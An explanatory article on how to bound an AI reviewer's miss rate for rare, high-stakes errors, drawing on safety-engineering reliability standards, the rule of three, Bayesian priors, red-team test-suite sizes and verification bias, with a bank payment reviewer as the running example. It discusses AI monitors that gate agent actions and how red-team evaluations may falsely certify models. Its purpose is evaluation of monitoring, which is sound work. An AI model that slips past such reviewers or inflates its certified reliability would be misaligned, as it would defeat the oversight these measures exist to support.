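# How to bound an AI reviewer's miss rate for rare, high-stakes errors

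## What a miss rate is and how low it has to be

An AI reviewer examines a piece of work and either approves or blocks it. The work may be a payment order, a change to a program, or a command that another AI system is about to run. OpenAI, for example, has a separate model decide whether its coding agent Codex may act outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent normally works. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer cut stops for human approval roughly 200-fold.

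A reviewer can block work that was fine, or it can approve work with a serious defect. Blocking good work wastes time and usually brings a complaint, but approving defective work may bring no complaint until the damage appears. Wrong approvals are therefore the more dangerous mistake. They are also harder to measure, because serious defects are rare and a good reviewer misses few of them. Bounding a reviewer's miss rate means showing, from a limited number of test cases, that it misses no more than a stated share of the serious defects in the work it reviews.

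### Four possible outcomes

A *case* is one item the reviewer must decide on. A *defective case* is one the reviewer should block because approving it would cause serious harm. All other cases are *sound*. A *miss* is the approval of a defective case.

Take an AI reviewer that handles 1,000,000 payment orders a year for a bank. One order in 10,000 is seriously defective (a forged invoice, say, or a payment to the wrong account), which makes 100 defective orders a year. A fairly good reviewer might have a year like this:

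| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective orders | 99 | 1 (miss) | 100 |
| Sound orders | 1,000 (false alarms) | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates come out of this table:

- The *miss rate* is the share of defective cases that the reviewer approves: 1 of 100, or 1%. Statisticians also call it the false-negative rate, and it equals one minus recall (or sensitivity).
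- The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the reviewer blocks: 1,000 of 999,900, or about 0.1%.
- The *prevalence* is the share of all cases that are defective: 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

The miss rate is the share of defective orders that the reviewer approves, so its denominator is the number of defective orders. Dividing the misses by the 998,901 approved orders instead gives about one defect per million, which sounds excellent but mostly reflects how rarely customers send defective orders. If a reviewer approved all 1,000,000 orders without checking them, 99.99% of the approved orders would still be sound.

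To fill in the top row in real operation, somebody has to establish which orders were truly defective, using a check that does not depend on the reviewer. This check is called the *reference standard*.

### Why accuracy hides misses

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The rubber stamp gets 999,900 of 1,000,000 decisions right, so it is 99.99% accurate even though it misses all 100 defects. The reviewer in the table catches 99 of the 100 defects but raises 1,000 false alarms. That makes 1,001 wrong decisions and an accuracy of 99.90%, so accuracy ranks this reviewer below the rubber stamp.

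The reason is visible if one writes accuracy out, with π for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

accuracy = 1 − π*m* − (1 − π)*f*

The miss rate has a weight of π in accuracy, here 0.0001, so going from no misses to missing every error lowers accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Raising the false alarm rate by a hundredth of a percentage point lowers accuracy by almost as much. A developer who tunes a reviewer for accuracy on ordinary traffic is therefore tuning it to raise fewer false alarms, and a buyer can learn almost nothing about misses from an accuracy figure.

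### From tolerated harm to a required miss rate

A low miss rate is only low relative to the number of defects that arrive and the damage each one does. If *N* is the number of cases a year, the expected number of defective cases that get through is

escapes per year = *N* × π × *m*

For the payment reviewer, that is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × *m*, or 100 × *m*. If the bank can accept one expected escape a year, the miss rate can be at most 1%. If it can accept only one every ten years, the limit is 0.1%.

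The tolerable miss rate has to be set outside the test. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that society, usually through a regulator, decides what risk is acceptable for a whole plant or aircraft, and a safety analysis then determines how much of that risk the software may contribute. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) describes British nuclear practice, in which a plant may not run at all above a certain level of risk, and below that level the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. By that standard, a bank whose reviewer has a 1% miss rate would have to reduce it to 0.5% if it could do so cheaply.

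The formula gives an average, so a bank that averages one escape a year will have more than one in some years. If each of the 100 defects independently has a 1% chance of getting through, about 37% of years will have no escapes, another 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. For a 95% chance of a year with no escapes, the bank would need a miss rate of about 0.05%, one-twentieth of the 1% rate.

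The required miss rate also depends on how many defective orders arrive. If fraudsters discover the bank and send 500 defective orders a year instead of 100, a reviewer with the same 1% miss rate will let through five a year instead of one. To keep misses at one a year, the miss rate would have to fall to 0.2%. The same is true if total order volume grows fivefold and the share of defective orders stays constant.

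Counting escapes treats all serious defects alike, which may be too crude. Suppose 10 of the 100 defective orders each year are large enough to threaten the bank itself, and its directors will accept one such escape in a century. That is 0.01 escapes a year from 10 defects, so the miss rate for large orders can be at most 0.1%, whatever the limit for the rest. A single miss rate over all 100 could look acceptable even if the reviewer did badly on those ten.

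### Estimates and upper bounds

Suppose a tester gives the reviewer 50 defective orders and it blocks them all. The *estimate* of the miss rate, misses divided by defective cases, is 0%. But a reviewer that really misses 5.8% of defects would still block all 50 about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. That 5.8% is the *upper bound* at 95% confidence, the highest miss rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 5% of the time. At that rate, nearly six defective orders a year would get past the bank's reviewer.

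The 95% means that a tester who applied the procedure to many reviewers, with fresh cases each time, would in the long run state a bound below the true miss rate for at most one in twenty of them. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular reviewer's miss rate is below its bound. That claim would also require an assumption, made before the test, about how good such reviewers tend to be. The bound isn't an estimate of the true rate either, which may be 4% or 0.1%.

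The 95% also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), the Indian edition of an international standard, lists the conditions for such a calculation to be valid. The test cases must follow the same distribution as the real ones, the test runs must be independent of each other, and some mechanism must detect any failure that occurs. If the 50 orders were easier to catch than real fraud, the true miss rate can be far above 5.8%, and no confidence level accounts for this. Selective reporting also makes the bound unreliable. If a developer tries twenty versions, each with a true miss rate of 5.8%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 50 cases.

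Certifying a bound is therefore a different act from reporting an estimate. The estimate is a best guess. To certify is to declare that the reviewer meets the target only if the upper bound, and not merely the estimate, is at or below it. Compare two reviewers against the bank's 1% target:

| | Defective cases faced | Misses | Estimate | Upper bound (95%) | Certified at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
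| Reviewer A | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% | No |
| Reviewer B | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% | Yes |

Reviewer A fails even though it has the better estimate and missed nothing in its 50 cases. It may well be the better reviewer, but whoever wants to rely on it has to show that its miss rate is low enough, and 50 cases are too few to do that. A 1% bound takes roughly 300 cases without a miss. Littlewood makes the same distinction for software in general, between the reliability that engineers can demonstrate before a system goes into use and the reliability it achieves.

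### The reviewer as a protection system

Safety engineers have used this kind of measure for decades. A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down ("trips" it) when dangerous conditions arise. Engineers call each occasion on which the system has to act a *demand*, and the chance that it then fails to act its *probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this is the natural measure for a system that rarely has to respond. Failures per hour make more sense for a control system, which has to hold a process steady all the time.

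An AI reviewer decides a million cases a year, but its protective function, like that of a reactor's protection system, comes into play only when there is a demand. The reviewer's demands are the 100 defective orders, and its miss rate is the probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a dangerous fault in a rarely used safety system can stay hidden for a long time, because it does no harm until a demand comes. Likewise, the reviewer's 998,900 correct approvals of sound orders are no evidence that it would have blocked the next forgery. Their formula for the frequency of hazardous events, demand rate times probability of failure on demand, is the same as the escapes formula.

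Littlewood argues that a program's failures can be given a probability because its future inputs are uncertain. This holds even though a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, whereas a sprinkler valve sticks at random. Nobody knows which defective orders will arrive next year or which of them the reviewer will miss, so the number of misses is uncertain.

The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). These are the bands for systems that seldom face a demand, as PR electronics, a manufacturer, lists them, with the payment example worked out alongside:

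| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Escapes a year at 100 defective orders |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to just under 10% | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to just under 1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to just under 0.01% | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The bank's 1% target is on the border between the two lowest levels. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), the first edition of the standard's general part, does not allow a claim for any single system of a failure rate below one in 100,000 demands, the lowest rate in the table. That edition is mainly about harm to people and the environment, but it can also be used where a failure would have serious economic consequences. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) works from the 2010 edition, in which engineers choose among the same four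 levels by comparing the risk at hand with the risk they accept.

However, the bands fit an AI reviewer only loosely. They apply where demands come at most once a year, according to Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. With 100 demands a year, the payment reviewer counts as a high-demand system, for which the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The loosest of those limits, for SIL 1, is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. One escape a year would be about eleven times that limit, so the reviewer would need a miss rate below about 0.09% to meet it. A bank may have good reasons to accept more risk to its money than a factory accepts to its workers, but then it should not describe its reviewer as "SIL 1".

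Lundteigen notes that engineers cannot always include systematic faults, which are built into the design, in their reliability calculations, so the standard requires them to keep such faults to a negligible level. Most of an AI reviewer's misses are of this kind, so those calculations may not cover them. Littlewood and colleagues also advised in 1998 against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because the networks' recommendations are hard to validate. The arithmetic and the practice of setting a target first still carry over from this field.

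That discipline held at the British reactor Sizewell B, even though the evidence fell short of the original target. The reactor's primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system stands behind it. The hard-wired system was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and Littlewood reports that the software-based system originally had the same requirement. The experts who weighed the evidence agreed that it supported only one in 1,000 for the software. The requirement was relaxed to that figure only after a re-examination of the whole plant's safety case found it good enough.

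A bank can do likewise if a second check stands behind its reviewer, but it has to account for both checks missing the same orders. Suppose a clerk catches 90% of defective orders. If the clerk's misses were independent of the reviewer's, the reviewer could miss 10% and the bank would still have only one escape a year. But an order that one checker misses tends to be a hard one, and Littlewood cites experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict. If the clerk catches only half of the defective orders the reviewer misses, a 10% miss rate gives five escapes a year, and the reviewer can miss at most 2% to keep escapes to one a year.

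### Fixing the false alarm rate with the target

Any reviewer can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything. Short of that, most reviewers have some setting, such as a cut-off on a risk score or the strictness of their instructions, that trades one error for the other. A made-up case gives an idea of the exchange rate. Let the reviewer score each order for risk, let the scores of sound and defective orders each follow a bell curve of the same width, and let the two curves lie four standard deviations apart, which is a good separation. Moving the cut-off then gives:

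| Miss rate | Escapes a year | False alarm rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.3% | 3,300 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.9% | 9,300 |
| 1% | 1 | 4.7% | 47,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 18% | 181,000 |

Every row describes the same reviewer at a different setting. If each blocked order takes ten minutes to check, the 1% setting requires about 7,800 hours of checking a year at the bank, the work of four or five people. A "1% miss rate" alone doesn't show whether the reviewer achieved it by distinguishing defective orders from sound ones or by blocking nearly one sound order in twenty.

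False alarms can also cancel the safety gained by catching more errors. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a needless trip of a railway signalling system puts the trains under manual control for a while, and in that time a person may wrongly send two trains into the same section. The operators of Sizewell B likewise had to keep needless reactor trips rare, partly for safety. With software agents, people may bypass the reviewer, which then misses every error. Trębacz and colleagues observed that users who tired of approval requests moved to a mode with no enforced limits, or wrote rules so broad that almost anything could run.

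OpenAI's team therefore reported both that its reviewer approved 99.1% of real escalated requests and that it blocked 90.3% of one set of synthetic harmful actions. For the bank, a usable target would be a miss rate of at most 1%, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%. Both rates have to be measured on the same version of the reviewer at the same setting. If the bank loosens the cut-off after the test because customers complain, the 1% bound no longer applies to the reviewer it is running.

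## How many defective cases a bound requires

To certify its reviewer at a 1% miss rate, the bank needs 299 defective orders and a reviewer that blocks every one of them. The number comes from a single equation. If the true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the reviewer blocks any one defective case with probability 1 − *m*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

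(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

### The rule of three

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, solves the equation by taking logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small *m* the logarithm of 1 − *m* is close to −*m*. So *n* × *m* is about 3, and

*m* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which the statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their keyhole operations. By the rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but can't rule out a lower one.

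The exact equation gives slightly smaller numbers than the rule:

| Upper bound (95%) | Defective cases, none missed | Rule of three | Years of the bank's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 300 |

A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. Extra confidence is much cheaper. For a 1% bound, 90% confidence takes 230 clean cases and 99% takes 459. (Some software prints a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is about 3.7/*n*. By that stricter reading the 1% bound takes 368 cases.)

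The last column assumes that someone knows whether each order is defective. To find 299 defective orders in ordinary traffic, the bank would have to check about three million orders with the reference standard, which would take half a million hours at ten minutes each. Only ten defective orders a year are large enough to threaten the bank itself. Its directors wanted a miss rate of at most 0.1% on those, and the 2,995 orders needed to show that would take about 300 years to arrive.

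### Why sound cases add nothing

The bank also handles 999,900 sound orders a year, and it would be convenient if they counted towards the bound. Suppose a test contains *D* defective cases and *S* sound ones, and the reviewer gets all of them right. With *f* for the false alarm rate, the probability of that result is

(1 − *m*)ᴰ × (1 − *f*)ˢ

The miss rate appears only in the first factor. Adding sound cases, even a million of them, changes only the second factor, so it doesn't help distinguish one miss rate from another. Sound cases are still useful for bounding the false alarm rate, and they are easy to get.

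The bank also gains nothing by applying the rule of three to all its orders. If a year of 1,000,000 orders produces no escapes, the rule gives an upper bound of three in a million on the prevalence times the miss rate. Dividing by the prevalence of 0.0001 gives a 3% bound on the miss rate, the same bound that 100 defective cases with no misses would give.

### Tests with misses

A reviewer can miss a case or two and still meet its target if the test includes more defective cases. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work for counts this low, since it gives a margin of zero when there are no misses. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events* (1997), an article in a journal of emergency medicine, warns that the common approximations cannot be applied to a study with no adverse events.

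The standard exact method is the one C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. If the reviewer misses *k* of *n* defective cases, the upper bound is the miss rate at which a result of *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *m*ⁱ (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. With *k* = 0 only the first term is left, and the equation is the one above. A spreadsheet gives the answer as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. For low miss rates the bound is close to a fixed numerator divided by *n*, so the rule of three is the first in a series:

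| Misses | Numerator | Cases for a 1% bound | Cases for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 773 | 7,752 |

One miss in a 299-case test raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%. A test planned with 174 more cases would have kept the bound at 1% despite that one miss.

Adding cases only after seeing a miss gives less confidence than planning the larger number from the start. Suppose the plan was 299 cases with no misses, the reviewer missed one, and the tester then ran another 174 cases to reach 473. A reviewer with a true miss rate of exactly 1% passes this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92% rather than 95%. A tester who may want to extend the test has to plan for it and use more cases at each stage.

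### The risk that a good reviewer fails

The 5% in these calculations protects the bank from a bad reviewer. It gives the developer of a good one no protection at all. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.5% is twice as good as the bank requires, yet it blocks 299 defective cases in a row only 22% of the time. The chance that a reviewer passes is called the *power* of the test:

| True miss rate | 299 cases, no miss allowed | 773 cases, up to three misses allowed |
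|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |

Both tests are equally strict with a reviewer whose miss rate is exactly at the limit. Because the larger test allows three misses (in about 775 cases, by the rule of thumb), reviewers well below the limit are much more likely to pass it than the smaller one. A reviewer with a 0.5% miss rate still has only about an even chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, the tester would need about 1,940 defective cases, or 19 years of the bank's traffic, with up to 12 misses allowed.

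So the size of the test should depend on how good the developer thinks the reviewer is. If its true miss rate is probably near 0.1%, the 299-case test needs few cases and usually succeeds. If the rate is probably near 0.5%, a test that small will most likely fail and waste the cases, and the failure won't show that the reviewer is unfit.

Engineers call the risk of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the trade-off for a bad system that fails ten times as often as a good one, holding the producer's risk at 5%. If the test ends at the first failure, the tester accepts the bad system more than half the time. If the test runs until the third failure, the consumer's risk drops to about 2%.

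### Prior beliefs and the dispute over them

None of this gives the probability that the bank's reviewer meets the target. To calculate that, the bank has to state, before the test, how probable it considers each possible miss rate. These probabilities are the *prior*. Bayesian statistics updates them with the test result, and the updated probabilities are the *posterior*.

The simplest prior treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. B. D. Jovanovic and P. S. Levy showed in 1997 that, after *n* clean cases, 95% of the posterior then lies below about 3/(*n* + 1). The bank would need 298 cases instead of 299, so the only practical change is that it could now say "there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%". For more optimistic priors, Jovanovic and Levy gave the bound 3/(*n* + *b*), where a larger *b* puts more weight near zero. A bank that expected a miss rate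 of about 1% before the test could set *b* to 100 and need only 199 clean cases.

The close match between 3/*n* and 3/(*n* + 1) is partly luck. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the priors statisticians commonly use to express ignorance lead to the rule. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, had already criticized the routine use of such priors because of this disagreement. With the Jeffreys prior, another respectable choice, about 190 cases with no misses would be enough for a 1% bound. Other priors in the same family can make the bound as small as one likes, whatever the number of cases. In most problems, a modest amount of data makes such differences negligible, but they remain important when the data contain no misses.

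Winkler and colleagues want analysts to put what they know into the prior instead. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays, which 167 patients have had without a reaction. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues assumed an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, which gave them an upper bound of 0.11%.

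That is a sixteenfold difference from the same 167 patients, and much of it comes from the curve Winkler and colleagues fitted to those two assumptions. The curve has a very sharp peak near zero and implies a 50% chance that the new agent's risk is below about 1.4 in a billion. A doctor could accept both assumptions and still find that implication absurd. However, when they varied the strength of the prior over a wide range, keeping the same average, the bound never went above 0.4%.

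Their second argument is that a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in a later calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had it. Using the average of a posterior based on expert opinion gave 5.3%. The rule of three gave a lower chance because it overstated the test's false-positive rate.

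The bank could make a similar mistake. Suppose the reviewer has caught all 299 defective orders in a test, and the bank must choose between it and a team of clerks who are known to miss 0.7% of defective orders. If the bank compares the clerks' 0.7% with the reviewer's bound of 1%, it will choose the clerks. The better figure for this choice is the reviewer's posterior average miss rate, which is 1 in 301, or 0.33%, even with a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely.

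Two readers, Browne and Eddings, replied in *Letters to the Editor*. Richard Browne spoke for investigators who don't want to use a prior. He pointed out that 3/*n* is 7.8% too high at 20 cases and offered 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more cases. He misprinted the exact formula, which Winkler and his co-authors corrected in their answer. They took the error as a sign that people need statistical understanding more than another shortcut, and added that with so few data, investigators are obliged to think hard about the prior.

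Wesley Eddings proposed reporting every miss rate under which the observed result is at least, say, one-eighth or one-thirty-second as probable as under the best-fitting rate. This method needs no prior. For a 1% limit, those two standards require 207 and 345 defective cases with no misses, compared with the usual 299. Winkler agreed that researchers should publish this information, but replied that decisions usually have to be made, and that researchers should then commit to a prior and show how much the result depends on it.

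Winkler's side has the stronger argument for planning. Certification is different, because the person who chooses the prior is often the one who wants the certificate. In the 3/(*n* + *b*) formula, setting *b* to 100 counts as about a hundred defective cases that nobody has run. A developer may have good grounds for claiming them, but the bank should see those grounds and agree to the value of *b* before the test.

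### The ceiling on what testing can prove

A clean test also says less about the future than people tend to expect. Take the prior that treats all miss rates alike. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the next *k* defective cases are clean too is the average of (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁺ᵏ over all miss rates divided by the average of (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which comes to

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

When *k* equals *n*, this probability is just over one half. If a bank's reviewer has blocked 299 defective orders in a row, it has about an even chance of blocking the next 299. If the bank receives 100 defective orders a year, the chance that the reviewer blocks them all is 75%. Raising that to 95% would require a record of 1,899 defective orders blocked without a miss.

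Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for running time. A program that has run for some period without failure has a 50:50 chance of running equally long again before it fails. With no other evidence, showing a median time to first failure of a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free running.

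The 3 in the rule of three is an upper limit on the average number of failures in another test of the same size. Tuyl and colleagues criticise the habit of reading it as the most failures to expect in that test. If the reviewer's miss rate were at the 1% bound, it would miss three of the next 299 defective orders on average, and four or more about 35% of the time.

A stronger prior raises the level of reliability a test can support, but only by assuming much of what the test was supposed to show. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a median life of a million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer must believe before the test that the system has a 46% chance of surviving a million hours.

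An extreme version of this puts half the prior on a miss rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly. After 299 defective cases without a miss, the probability that the reviewer will never miss one is then 99.7%, whereas the formula above gives zero. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts how Haldane looked for a rule with this property in 1932, so that a pattern without exceptions so far could have a positive probability of never having one. This prior may be reasonable for a law of nature, but a miss rate of exactly zero isn't credible to begin with for an AI reviewer that faces forgers.

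Aircraft control software may be required to have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at that rate, a test of a single copy would on average take more than a million years to reach its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Finding and fixing faults and then extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer and longer to find.

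An AI reviewer avoids one of these obstacles, the time needed to run the tests. Butler and Finelli concede that a system with very infrequent inputs could be shown to meet even their extreme targets if testers could run the inputs much faster than they arrive. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing would take 16 days. A reviewer that takes ten seconds per order could work through 29,956 defective orders in about 83 hours. So the bank is short of confirmed defective orders, which must differ enough from one another to count as independent cases.

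The ceiling is therefore practical, and a target of 1% is well below it. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Some industries have set limits in advance on more ambitious targets. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. To support even that figure by testing alone, the bank would need the 29,956 clean cases in the last row of the first table.

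### An audit of red-team tests

Developers of AI models run a similar kind of test when they *red-team* a model, that is, try to provoke it into harmful output. A prompt designed to do so corresponds to a defective case, and a harmful answer to a miss. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the zero-miss arithmetic to such tests in July 2026. The central quantity is the probability of false certification, the chance that a model with a given true harm rate gets through all the prompts without one harmful answer:

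| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These figures show how little a clean result can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one when the harm is rare. They are not the odds that a model with a clean result is unsafe, because calculating those odds would again require a prior.

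Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the two most cited suites, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, and a clean run on the largest suite gives 0.14%. Kaur therefore considers the existing suites adequate for common harms and objects to the view that they are worthless.

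Comparing two models takes more cases than certifying one. If a new model halves a 1% harm rate, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% to 59% across the eight suites. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Kaur ran no models on the suites. The audit calculates its figures from the size of each suite and an assumed harm rate, using mathematics that Kaur acknowledges is elementary. The figures treat all prompts as independent, although many are variations on one another and so count for less. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, consists of 250 safe prompts and measures how often a model refuses them. These are sound cases in the bank's terms, so a perfect score on them would put no bound on the miss rate. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The real position is probably somewhat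 worse than the count of seven out of eight suggests.

Kaur also suggests basing the standard of proof on the costs of being wrong instead of using the conventional 95%. Suppose the bank thinks its reviewer is equally likely to have a miss rate of 1% or 0.5%, and that using it if the rate is 1% would cost 100 times as much as delaying unnecessarily if the rate is 0.5%. The bank should then use the reviewer only if the test shifts the odds towards 0.5% by a factor of at least 100. This requires the reviewer to catch 915 defective cases without a miss, whereas catching 299 would shift the odds by a factor of only about 4.5. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same standard would require 9,204 cases.

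Passive lists of prompts are also an inefficient way to tell good models from bad. Suppose a skilled team finds harm in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, from a list where a bad model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. To rely on this comparison, the team would have to measure how often it finds harm in a model known to be bad and in an acceptable one. Kaur found that developers almost never report the rate for known bad models. In nine of their public safety documents, only one result came with the exact numbers of both harmful answers and prompts. Without both numbers, a reader cannot calculate an upper bound.

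## Estimating misses from real traffic

The bank's own traffic contains about 100 defective orders a year that could serve as test cases, but the bank usually learns only about the ones its reviewer blocks. Customers complain about blocked orders, which prompts a clerk to look into them, while nobody rechecks approved orders after the money goes out.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, has a similar gap in its records. It uses AI judges to find faults in the tools' answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and that a second model re-examined all of these failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The team then reduced false alarms, partly by running some judges up to five times on an answer and passing it as soon as one run passed it. On its own, that rule cannot reduce misses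 and may add some. The team considered real failures too rare in live traffic to measure misses there directly, so they tested the judges on synthetic failures instead.

### Verification bias and its correction

A miss rate calculated only from checked cases is wrong if the reviewer's verdict influenced which cases people checked. Medical researchers call this error *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, the estimated sensitivity is too high. The estimated miss rate is therefore too low.

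Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example of a screening programme for cancer with 500 patients. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few with a normal scan do:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Patients per biopsy | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 1.33 | 67 |
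| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each of those five missed cancers represents ten. The scan probably missed about 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%.

This is the correction that the researchers Begg and Greenes proposed. It divides each checked case by its chance of being checked. For a reviewer that approves *A* cases and blocks *B*, let *a* be the share of checked approvals that turn out to be defective, and *b* the same share for checked blocks. Then

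miss rate = *Aa* / (*Aa* + *Bb*)

The difference can be just as large with real patients. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analyze data on 2,688 people who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them also had the invasive test that settles whether they have coronary artery disease. Correcting for this raises the estimated miss rate from 2.5% to 18% (95% interval 7% to 32%).

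The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, who had the second test depended only on chance or recorded facts such as age. The assumption fails if doctors also went by unrecorded signs of disease. A method that allows for this put the miss rate in the same data at 29%. A bank has the same problem if it relies on clerks to pick out approved orders that "look odd", but can avoid it by drawing orders at random with known probabilities. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), a study of algorithms that classify patients from their health records, found that weights based on such probabilities removed substantial bias. Sensitivity was still the least precise of the measures, with intervals about 23 percentage points wide.

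The estimate is imprecise because the checks find so few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 normal scans would lower the corrected miss rate from 43% to 23%. Finding one would lower it to 13%, and finding none would lower it to zero. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected miss rate of zero. A single missed case among the women checked would have raised it to 30%. In their simulations, checking a tenth of the people in a study of 5,000 measured the test's accuracy about as precisely as checking everyone in a study of 100.

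### Auditing the approved pile

Suppose the bank's reviewer blocks 2,000 of the 1,000,000 orders in one year, and clerks check all 2,000 and find 95 defective. The other 998,000 orders are the *approved pile*, which contains every miss. Auditors draw 3,000 orders at random from this pile and check them against the reference standard, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes an order.

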